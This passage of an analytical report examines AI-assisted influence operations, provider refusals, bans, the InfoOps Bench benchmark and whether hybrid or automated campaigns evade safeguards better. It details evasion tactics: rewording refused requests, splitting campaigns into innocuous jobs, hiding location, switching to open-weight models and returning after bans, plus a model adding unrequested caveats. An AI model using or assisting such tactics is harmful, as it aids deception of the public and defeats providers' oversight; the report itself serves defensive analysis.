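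Interaction itself seems to increase persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people across earlier studies, but interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages after accounting for other features of the studies. Timm and colleagues found a similar pattern with only 33 participants. A model that debated them, using personal details and invented statistics, had a 51% chance of shifting their opinion, compared with 32% for a written human argument. Short messages can still persuade within a conversation, as the results for AI messages of human length suggest, but the participant reads several in a row from the same partner.

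Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a closer imitation of bulk comments in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They took messages that many accounts had posted word for word in two American disinformation campaigns of 2020, one claiming the election was stolen and the other about the pandemic, and had ChatGPT reword them. They then showed 1,200 people either the identical posts, the reworded ones or unrelated posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts each person saw repeated the campaign's message.

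Neither identical nor reworded posts significantly increased belief in the campaigns' claims across the whole sample. People who saw reworded posts thought that more of the public agreed with the claim than people who saw unrelated posts did. Identical posts had no significant effect on perceived agreement, but the difference between identical and reworded posts was not significant either. This is weak evidence that rewording works better than exact repetition, although it fits operators' use of batches of comments to simulate agreement. Such comments might make an opinion look popular without convincing readers that it is right.

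Dash and colleagues argue that repeated exposure over weeks could have a stronger effect than their single session. That is plausible, but their participants saw a far higher concentration of campaign messages than in an ordinary feed, and the claims were already several years old.

A field test with real comments would avoid some of these problems. University of Zurich researchers ran one on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, their undisclosed AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that people reviewed the comments before posting. Unlike the targets of an influence operation, however, the forum's users had asked strangers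 to change their minds.

The evidence from willing readers applies better to placed articles. Someone who opens a No Bell article on an African news site has chosen to read it and, if they finish it, may react much like a respondent in the GPT-3 experiment. Private conversations resemble the 2026 experiments even more closely. When the Iranian exiles' AI agent posed as a real activist, the activist's contacts already had a reason to trust him, an advantage none of the paid persuaders had. No one has published a measurement of whether those chats changed anyone's mind.

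## What provider safeguards stopped and what they missed

AI providers' published cases overrepresent safeguard failures, because an operator who gave up after one refusal, or who never got past a block on their country, would leave little to report. The safeguards may therefore have stopped more than these cases show.

### The refusal to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help design a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had a draft plan, which OpenAI describes as having six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would attack her position on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and emailing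 complaints to Japanese politicians. They would use fake accounts, and any local internet users they could win over, to stir up anger about the cost of living. They would play up US tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The posts OpenAI found under the campaign's hashtag began in late October and did not appear to come from its models, which fits that conclusion.

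The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but the plan was fairly complete before the user asked for help. The refusal also caused little delay. One YouTube channel that took part dates from 27 October, as do all the posts of one Pixiv account. ChatGPT might have improved the campaign, for instance by catching the awkward Japanese in the first version of the hashtag. The campaign's audience was tiny, but platforms quickly removed many of its accounts and the unit's other work on Western platforms also did badly, so the small audience is not evidence that ChatGPT's help would have improved the campaign.

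The user could also still access ChatGPT two weeks after the refusal, and had been using it to edit reports on other operations. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate about the Takaichi plan but too broad for the whole case, since the article itself mentions the edited reports. Those reports did help OpenAI. If the user had stayed away after the refusal, the company would have known about a plan without knowing that anyone had carried it out.

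### Other refusals and partial answers

The staff behind Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT for public information about the dissident Li Ying and for short comments insulting him that they could direct at his team's X account. According to OpenAI, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. It did write comments about electricity prices in which the same staff posed as Americans. The outcomes differed because a false identity, unlike an insult, often cannot be recognised from the text alone.

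A user in the other Chinese group, Tech and Tariffs, asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis, keep logs and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it for surveillance. This limit was reasonable, because advice on storage is easy to find and collection is what would make the system a surveillance tool. The user could still have asked another model how to collect the data.

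Claude's most important refusal may have been in the Central African Republic, where the Russian-speaking coordinator wanted to name real people as militants. Anthropic says the aim was to get the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic does not say whether the people could still be identified from the resulting material. If they could not, the refusal may have protected them from arrest or worse, even though the radio propaganda continued.

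In the Malaysian case, the operators had to reword some requests, including one for a fabricated dossier, which Claude identified as material for political defamation, and language that evoked a psychological operation. For a user working for Russian state media, Claude only marked some claims as unverified, which helps an honest journalist but not an operator who already knows that a claim is shaky. The user told Claude to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

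### Why translation, editing and reports usually passed

Most of what operators asked for was ordinary office work. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" because only their context shows whether they are abusive. For example, a Russian-speaking member of Trolling Stone asked for an article about the prisoner Konstantin Rudnev in Argentine Spanish. Rudnev's lawyer or a relative might have asked for the same thing. The deception was in the fake news Pages that would publish the article, and the operator did not need to mention those Pages when requesting the translation.

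Refusing more translation requests would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with influence operations. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an operation, and that a model refuses 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would refuse about 100 honest ones and, on average, 0.9 from an operation, which is about 111 honest requests for each one from an operation. These figures are hypothetical, but the result would be similar for any abuse that is rare and hard to tell from normal use.

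This does not excuse everything that passed. The Kenyan operator explicitly told Claude to make batches of tweets look like spontaneous comments rather than a coordinated campaign. The Chinese status reports openly described harassing dissidents and abusing platforms' complaint systems. Polishing those reports saved time for people running a campaign of intimidation, though it arguably did little extra harm, since the events were over and the superior would have received the reports anyway. A model that refused to plan one operation might reasonably have refused to edit reports on others.

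### InfoOps Bench

Threat reports give examples of refusals but not how often they happen. InfoOps Bench, which Quelle and colleagues published in July 2026, measures how often 17 models from 8 providers refuse to write social media posts promoting claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources are spreading.

The claims come from a monitoring system that collects about a million articles and posts a week. Software extracts specific allegations and removes any it has seen before. A language model then rates each one from 1 to 10 for the harm it would do if it were false and many citizens believed it. Another model checks the claims using mainstream news and fact-checking sites, and the scores exclude those it finds true. Each week the benchmark tests every model on 50 high-harm claims, wording each request in four ways, from a plain request to more elaborate ones that simulate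 an operator who expects a refusal. None of the four versions gives the claim's source or indicates whether it is true.

A separate model judges each response. It records whether the response contains a usable post and whether the post amplifies the claim by making it more harmful, preserves it, or attenuates it by removing most or all of the harmful part. If *A* is the percentage of responses that amplify the claim and *P* the percentage that preserve it, the model's integrity score is

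100 − (*A* + *P*).

A model can score high without refusing, because a post with the harmful part removed also counts in the model's favour. The judge agreed with human labels on this main measure 92.3% of the time.

Integrity ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the highest-scoring model from each provider. Its last column comes from a control test in which the models had to promote 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

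| Model | Integrity | Wrote a post | Amplified the claim | Promoted the uncontroversial facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 19.1% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 74.7% | 52.8% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 55.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 38.3% | 67.4% | 17.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 36.2% | 82.7% | 1.5% | 98% |
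| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 33.5% | 85.0% | 15.8% | 91% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 24.4% | 86.9% | 6.1% | 99% |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 12.1% | 99.8% | 66.5% | 95% |

The provider mattered more than the model's size. Anthropic's three models all scored above 86%, while Mistral's three scored about 9% to 12% and often added invented, damaging details to the original claim. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post but weakened or omitted the claim in more than half of cases. Across the models, compliance was highest for the direct request, so operators would generally have gained little from a cleverer approach.

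Quelle and colleagues warn that some high scores partly reflect a reluctance to write about politics at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added unrequested advice about journalism ethics even to harmless facts, which the judge counted as attenuation. But this explains only part of its score, since it promoted 70% of the uncontroversial facts compared with 9% of the state-backed claims.

Censorship affected some of the Chinese models. In a second control test, DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted only 18% of well-documented facts critical of China, compared with 96% of uncontroversial ones. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before Kimi K3 could answer them. Such a filter can raise a model's integrity score, but it exists to protect the Chinese government from criticism, so it would make little sense to rely on it against Chinese propaganda.

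Even against a model that scores 91%, an operator would need only about 11 attempts on average to get one usable post, if each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model will probably refuse some claims every time. Most operators would presumably switch to another model well before the eleventh try.

The benchmark is a good test of how models handle a harmful claim in a single English request. But operators in the published cases often wanted content that might not have scored high enough for harm to enter the test, such as a comment about electricity bills with a link to a real news story, or praise for a Kenyan minister. Many also needed text in Spanish, French or Bengali, and Quelle and colleagues expect that testing only in English understates how often models comply in other languages. The benchmark also doesn't cover what a provider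 might do after the model answers, such as investigating the account.

### Blocks on countries

Operators in Russia, China and Iran got past the blocks on their countries, mostly by hiding their location. According to OpenAI, the Russians promoting the International Burke Institute did this. Other operators worked from places that weren't blocked, such as Pakistan, the Philippines, Kenya and France.

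The blocks still have some use. They add some cost and inconvenience, though nobody knows how many potential users they keep out. They also make users who hide their location a little more conspicuous, although plenty of people in China and Iran presumably do the same to get help with homework or code. The operators in these cases, who had salaries or clients, evidently found the inconvenience tolerable.

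### Patterns, matches and tips

A single request, such as one for a comment about tariffs, reveals little, so OpenAI says its investigators look at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. An account looks more suspicious if it requests dozens of such comments in the voices of people from several countries, then asks for help with a report on the number posted. Matching posts on supposedly unconnected accounts can then provide the evidence of deception missing from the requests.

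Old cases help investigators link new activity to known operations. The Chinese law enforcement user mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In May 2024, OpenAI had exposed a site with that name in its logo and linked it to Spamouflage, so the name connected the user's reports to that operation.

Other investigations started with a tip from another company. OpenAI found No Bell through a lead from Meta, and each company had part of the evidence. Meta could see who administered a Facebook Page but not a manager's feedback on a draft, which was in OpenAI's records.

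Another lead from Meta exposed "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation whose accounts argued both for and against US tariffs, some posing as disgruntled American veterans. Meta had described the same actor in 2022, noting that it posted during the Chinese working day, when most Americans were asleep. OpenAI found that by 2025 the operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post. They may have read Meta's report, though choosing when to post is also basic marketing. Publishing how investigators caught an operation can help other companies find it, but can also help the operators fix their mistakes.

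Anthropic found seven of the nine operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems and investigations. The Central African case started with the tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan one with a tip from OpenAI. After its bans, Anthropic gave other companies identifying details from most of the cases, such as website addresses and account names. It also built new detection based on how several of the operations behaved.

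Bans can come after an operation has already published a lot. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM Company's network of fake news sites early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites were publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the bans in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 onwards, so the network had been running for at least eleven weeks before it was banned. It published thousands of articles in all.

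Requests that the model did not refuse sometimes gave investigators their best evidence. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI traced generated social media posts to a website full of copied research that its models had not written. Dark Clark's reports to superiors described activities that OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to connect. If the model had refused to help with the first report, the operators could have written the reports themselves, and OpenAI would have lost the case.

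### Operators who came back

Operators can return after a provider bans their accounts. OpenAI first banned the Iranian operation STORM-2035 in August 2024, and in June 2025 reported banning it again. After returning, the operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian to write about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. Their X accounts posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela, and supported causes such as Scottish independence and Irish reunification.

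The operators had apparently become more careful. The original operation's generated content appeared on X, Instagram and several websites, which gave investigators connections to follow. After the operation returned, OpenAI found its public comments only on X, and the operators seemed to be keeping different strands of work separate. They made at least one mistake, when an account that usually wrote about Scotland in English posted about Gaza in Spanish. The first ban may have reduced the operation to a single platform, or the operators may have moved the rest of their work to tools that OpenAI could not see.

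"Stop News" also returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators were still supplying the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain but generating far fewer images. VIGINUM had noticed the same decline and said it began when Meta and OpenAI published their reports on the operation. Exposure seems to have changed the operators' methods, although they may have found that the images weren't working.

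The operators put more effort into short videos instead. They typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a script and had it translated into French. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader that was not made with OpenAI's models. In the most elaborate cases, ChatGPT wrote descriptions of individual shots, apparently for another company's video generator. The operation gained little audience after returning to ChatGPT. Its most popular video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that people were sharing the videos, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

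High Five's operators at the marketing company in the Philippines tried several times to come back after their first ban. OpenAI's tip about Kenya also concerned a returning user, and led Anthropic to an operator using Claude. Anthropic expects further attempts in Bangladesh, where one person had already used 29 Claude accounts.

These cases show that bans are often temporary, but they provide little evidence of how long each ban delays an operation. OpenAI does not give the dates on which STORM-2035 and "Stop News" resumed using its models, and it can describe only the returning operators it caught. The clearest sign of real disruption is still A2Z, whose identified accounts stopped posting through several election periods before its operators found another model.

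### Models out of the provider's reach

Operators can also turn to other providers' models without waiting for a ban. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models. The user behind No Bell combined ChatGPT with Gemini. When a user does this, each provider's investigators see less of the pattern they need, which is one reason the tips between companies matter.

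Sharing leads does not help with open-weight models, where the only remaining safeguard is the developer's training. InfoOps Bench suggests that this safeguard is often weak. Google's Gemma 4 31B preserved or amplified the state-backed claims in 78.3% of responses, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 66.5%. The Chinese law enforcement unit said it had tried local models, so it probably had an alternative when ChatGPT refused the Takaichi plan.

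## Whether hybrid operations evade safeguards better than automated ones

Hybrid operations seem well placed to get around safeguards because their staff can reword a refused request, write by hand what a model won't write, sign up with another provider, and notice when an account is attracting attention. An automated operation does only what somebody planned in advance. Some evidence supports each part of this argument, but human operators also cause operations to be caught.

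### Four meanings of "evade"

An operation can evade safeguards in four senses:

- The model complies, so the operator gets usable output.
- The account lasts, meaning that the provider doesn't ban the operator.
- The posts stay up, along with the fake accounts and websites that carry them.
- The operator stays unidentified, so nobody can name the people or organisation behind the campaign.

Provider safeguards directly affect whether the model complies and whether the account lasts. Platforms, web hosts and editors decide whether posts stay up, and anyone from a provider to a journalist might identify the operator. An operation can succeed on some of these measures and fail on others, as the table shows. People did much of the work in the table's first two cases, and software did the posting in the other two.

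| Operation | Did the model comply? | Did the account last? | Did the posts stay up? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Yes, for promotional posts | No | The website did | Users in Russia, organisation unknown |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | No for the plan, yes for a report on it | For at least two weeks after the refusal | Platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, by the user's count | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement |
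| LKM Company | Yes | No | Unknown after the ban | A French advertising agency |
| Reply network on X | Yes, with an OpenAI model and then an open-weight one | Not needed for the open-weight model | Long enough to reach 130,000 posts | Unknown |

The Burke Institute's operators lost their ChatGPT accounts, but the Council on Foreign Relations found the institute's website still publishing afterwards. The reply network that Linvill and Warren traced arguably evaded safeguards the most, even though some of its posts displayed a model's instructions. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and the operations would rank differently depending on whether one counted only bans or only surviving posts.

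### Requests that look like ordinary work

A person can divide a campaign into small jobs and ask for help with each one without mentioning the campaign. OpenAI saw hackers do this. When its models refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. A request to translate an article or shorten a caption is even harder to recognise as part of a deceptive campaign.

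The closest thing to a measurement is a pair of tests that Anthropic described in an April 2026 update on its election safeguards. The first used simulated multi-turn conversations modelled on the step-by-step tactics of people trying to misuse Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. The second tested whether a model would plan and run an entire influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, two of the models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, so they were evidently capable of much of the work they had refused.

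The simulated human got an inappropriate response in 6% to 10% of cases, while the autonomous campaign got almost nothing. The difference does not show how much a human in the loop helps, because the tests used different tasks and scoring. In the simulated-human test, an appropriate response to an ambiguous request might include some help, whereas the campaign test counted refusals.

A fully automated operation can also use a model for only part of a campaign. LKM Company's software asked Claude for articles in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links each. A legitimate publisher might send the same request. The software then published the articles itself, so its requests to Claude did not need to mention publication.

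InfoOps Bench provides some evidence against the idea that human ingenuity gets more out of a model, because the plainest request worked best. Quelle and colleagues meant that request to represent an operator who just feeds in claims at scale. However, the benchmark uses fixed wording, while a real person could adapt after each refusal.

Small, ordinary requests are therefore more likely to evade safeguards, but automated systems make them too. A model has more reason to refuse when a request reveals more of the campaign, whether a person or a program sends it.

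### Doing by hand what a model refuses

When a model refuses a request, staff can fill the gap, as they did in the Takaichi campaign and in the Central African Republic. An unattended program may be left with nothing to publish.

Whether this counts as evasion depends on what the safeguard was meant to do. It did not stop the campaign, but it may have denied the operator cheap, fluent text. By Musser's estimates, writing a refused post by hand costs at least 18 times as much as generating it. A police unit with 300 staff could absorb the extra cost, but the lone operator in Bangladesh probably could not have, at least at the same volume.

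A human operator can fill in for a model that refuses a request only if they have the skill to do the task. Someone who needed the model because they don't speak Spanish can't easily write the Spanish comment it refused to produce. Software can also send a refused request to a different model. People have a clearer advantage when the refused task isn't text, such as putting up a poster or persuading an editor.

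### Moving to another model

Operators already look to more than one AI provider, as those behind "Stop News" did for their videos. According to OpenAI, a Chinese-speaking group of hackers who used ChatGPT to write phishing messages also researched further automation through DeepSeek. If one provider bans such users, they already know of others they could try.

A2Z seems to support the view that automated operations evade safeguards less well than hybrid ones, because its identified accounts fell silent for months after OpenAI's ban. But that may have been because it depended on one provider, not because it had few staff. The reply network on X, which was at least as automated, moved from an OpenAI model to an open-weight one within about a month of an embarrassing failure. Somebody presumably made that change by hand, but it didn't require anyone to write or approve the posts, and the owner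 of any automated operation can do the same.

Software may sometimes be able to respond to detection without a human operator. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Influence operations could automate some of their responses in a similar way, because a suspended account is also a clear sign of detection. Recovering what the account had built up, such as real followers or an editor's trust, is harder to automate.

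### The irregular pace of human work

People post at odd intervals, take breaks and get distracted. A simple program posts on schedule, which can make it easier to spot. *The Moltbook Illusion* tested this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents post by themselves on a timer and others post when their owners prompt them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified them by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between their posts,

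*CV* = *σ*/*μ*,

where *μ* is the average gap and *σ* is the standard deviation. An account that posts after gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes has a coefficient of about 0.03. One that posts after gaps of 5, 20 and 65 minutes has the same average gap, but a coefficient of about 0.85.

A 44-hour shutdown of the site helped check the method. Agents on a timer could restart by themselves, while the others had to wait for their owners. In the first days after the restart, the method classified 47.9% as autonomous. This fell to 39.3% over the next few days, as expected if owners were coming back. The agents classified as autonomous also posted about twice as often, with a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0.

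This is good evidence that human involvement can leave a trace in the timing of posts. It is weaker evidence about covert operations, because Moltbook's agents had no particular reason to hide their rhythm, and a program can be written to post irregularly. Many of the agents were also short-lived, and 474 of the 629 authors first classified as autonomous posted nothing more during the extended observation period.

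Older experiments tested hybrid accounts more directly. In a Twitter experiment described in *Social Bots* (2017), people wrote the content for a network of otherwise automated accounts. The accounts evaded important indicators used by BotOrNot, a bot detector of the time. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) reported that any human involvement was enough to confuse detectors that classified accounts by their features.

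These findings support the case for hybrids, but they are old and concern social media platforms, not AI providers. In the 2017 experiment, people mainly contributed by writing the text, which a language model can now do. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data were less accurate against a network of accounts run by language models. Automated operations may therefore be able to avoid detection in some ways that once required people.

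According to *TeleTwin*, researchers shifted their attention from individual accounts to coordination because sophisticated operations mixed automated accounts with human-run ones. They now look for accounts that share the same links, repeat the same material or act at nearly the same moment. Human operators don't help an operation avoid this kind of detection if they all post the same material. On 4 June 2026, accounts in the UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag, a pattern that would look suspicious whether people or software had posted them.

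*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that campaign-level analysis is often retrospective, hard to use in real time and liable to miss new tactics. An operation whose accounts are not individually detected as bots may therefore gain some time before anyone notices the coordination.

Human operators' activity may be irregular from minute to minute, but it can still follow a working week. OpenAI banned users who wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm but were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. They also prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, rather than the Traditional Chinese normally used in Hong Kong.

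### How operators expose themselves

The main objection to the view that hybrid operations evade safeguards better is that human operators tell the AI provider things an automated program would have no reason to mention. Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT write their reports to a superior, which gave OpenAI an account of their front organisation, its employees and its campaigns. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

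Staff reveal themselves in small ways as well as in long reports. One worker in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Burke Institute's operators used Russian to tell the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. Some documents that Iranian users gave Claude had their institution's branding in the footers, which helped Anthropic confirm who they worked for.

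Uploaded reports can also reveal an operation's methods. The staff behind Data Center Bandwagon had ChatGPT edit reports on how they planned to keep their Facebook accounts active. OpenAI learned from these reports what the operators thought would get them caught and what kind of company probably employed them.

Even a minor use of a chatbot can expose a much larger operation. If the Burke Institute's operators had written their own promotional posts, OpenAI would have had much less reason to look at the institute's website.

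However, these disclosures came from what people asked the chatbot to do, and a hybrid operation doesn't have to make those requests. A small team could approve every post by hand and never show a provider an internal report. Written instructions for an automated system can also be as revealing as such a report. The operator of the UAE campaign stored a statement of its mission in the set-up file of an AI persona called "Deadshot", so that the model would follow it in hundreds of sessions. The file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

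Automated operations tend to expose their infrastructure. LKM's roughly 70 news sites looked independent, but they shared hosting behind a single deployment, which allowed Anthropic to trace them to one Claude user. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic used details from the user's account to map the rest of the operation. Developers who ask for help with code may reveal every site and account a campaign uses, whereas staff who write memos may reveal who commissioned it.

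The published cases probably exaggerate how careless operators are, because providers can write detailed case studies only about users who have given them details. An operator who asks for three translations a week and never explains what they are for is unlikely to appear in a report, even if the provider bans the account.

### Where the model runs

A fully automated operation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider account to lose. The provider's only remaining safeguard is the model's training, which others can undo by retraining the model.

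The same is true for a staffed operation that uses a local model. The table gives an example of each combination and shows how investigators learned of it.

| | A provider's model | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People handled the content | No Bell: a lead from Meta | Chinese law enforcement teams: reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit |
| Software posted the content | LKM Company: Anthropic's own investigation | Reply network on X: instructions left in public posts |

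In both examples with open-weight models, the evidence came from sources other than the model's developer, and more careful operators would have hidden much of it.

How well an operation evades a provider's safeguards may therefore depend most on whether the provider can monitor the model it uses. A careful automated operation with a local model could avoid a ban more reliably than a careful human team using ChatGPT. It would still have to get past the safeguards of the platforms that carry its posts, and the arguments about human pace mostly concern those safeguards.

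### What the number of disclosures can show

Most disclosed operations involved a lot of human work. That might mean hybrids are common or that investigators are good at finding them, and the disclosures alone aren't enough to tell which.

Suppose that companies had disclosed 30 hybrid operations and 6 fully automated ones. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table. If *N* operations of a given kind exist, investigators detect a share *d* of them, and companies publish every case they detect, the number of disclosures is

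*D* = *N* × *d*.

Very different combinations of *N* and *d* produce the same 30 and 6.

| Hybrids that exist | Share detected | Automated operations that exist | Share detected | Which kind evades detection better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 20 | 30% | Neither |
| 300 | 10% | 8 | 75% | Hybrids |
| 40 | 75% | 60 | 10% | Automated operations |

In the second row, hybrids are 37.5 times as common as automated operations and much harder to find. In the third, automated operations are more common, but most go undetected. A reader who sees only the disclosures could not tell which of these scenarios is true. If automated disclosures rose from 6 to 12 next year, the cause could be twice as many operations or twice the detection rate.

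The real record is harder to interpret than the example because companies don't publish everything they detect. A company that prefers to publish notable cases, as Anthropic does, may be more likely to report unusual automated systems than routine operations in which people write the comments. Investigators also often can't tell who or what posted the content, so the counts depend on how they classify unclear cases.

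Two separate detectors could help to estimate the missing total, much as biologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many they catch both times. Imagine that an AI provider finds 20 hybrid operations and a social media platform finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The platform has found half of the provider's 20. If its 15 are also half of all the hybrids, the total is

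20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Repeating the calculation for automated operations would let researchers compare their detection rate with that of hybrid ones. But the calculation assumes that the two companies find operations independently, and in practice they send each other tips. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small. The calculation also can't count operations that ran a local model, because the provider had no chance of finding them.

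### How long operations lasted

Time to detection would be another useful measure, but nobody seems to have published it systematically. Dates in the case studies put some rough limits on it.

| Operation | Early dated activity | Enforcement or exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | Late October 2025 | Platforms removed almost 200 accounts | A few days, by the user's account |
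| Trolling Stone | Facebook Pages registered in mid-October 2025 | OpenAI reported bans in February 2026 | Under five months |
| Bogus Bylines | First known article in July 2025 | OpenAI reported bans in October 2026 | About 15 months |
| International Burke Institute | Website registered in February 2025 | OpenAI reported bans in August 2026 | About 18 months |
| LKM Company | Coordinated articles on 11 September 2025 | Anthropic's ban, between December 2025 and August 2026 | 11 to 51 weeks |
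| Malaysian platform | News site registered on 10 May 2026 | Anthropic's ban, by the end of August 2026 | Under four months for the site |

The first four operations relied heavily on people, and their gaps range from days to a year and a half. The last two relied more on software, and their gaps fall within that range. Neither kind has a visible advantage, but the figures are too rough to rule one out. Some gaps start when a website was registered, which may have been long before the operators used a model. The Takaichi figure concerns social media accounts, while most of the others concern bans by an AI provider.

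Even with precise dates, the table would omit the operations that matter most, because those still running undetected have no end date. If hybrid operations were much better at avoiding detection, the longest-lived ones would be missing.

A provider could run a fairer test by giving the same campaign brief to two teams of testers using the same model. In one team, people would approve and submit each request; in the other, software would do so. The provider's investigators would not know which accounts belonged to the test. The teams could compare how much usable material they got, how many days their accounts lasted, and how much the investigators worked out about them. Varying the amount of paperwork separately would show whether the people or their reports exposed the operation.

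### Narrower claims that survive

Without such a test, there isn't good evidence that hybrids generally evade safeguards better or worse than automated operations. A more reasonable claim is that a model will help more readily with separate, ordinary-looking tasks than with a whole campaign described openly. Anthropic's tests point that way, although they don't match. This would favour hybrids over an agent told to run everything, but not over a simple script that asks for one article at a time.

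Human staff probably make an operation less dependent on any one AI provider, because they can continue with hand-written posts or offline work while they look for another model. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and it concerns recovering from a refusal or ban more than avoiding one.

The 2017 experiment suggests that human involvement could help accounts on platforms evade detectors that judged each account individually. Accounts with human involvement may not have the same advantage against current detection methods, which also look for coordination, or over fully automated accounts whose text is written by a modern model.

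The claim about self-exposure has the most case evidence. Operators who enter internal reports, contracts or instructions into a provider's model make it easier to identify them and their other activities. How often this happens is unknown, because providers mostly write about the users who did it. An operation that uses a local model for both its content and its paperwork avoids this risk, whether it is hybrid or automated.
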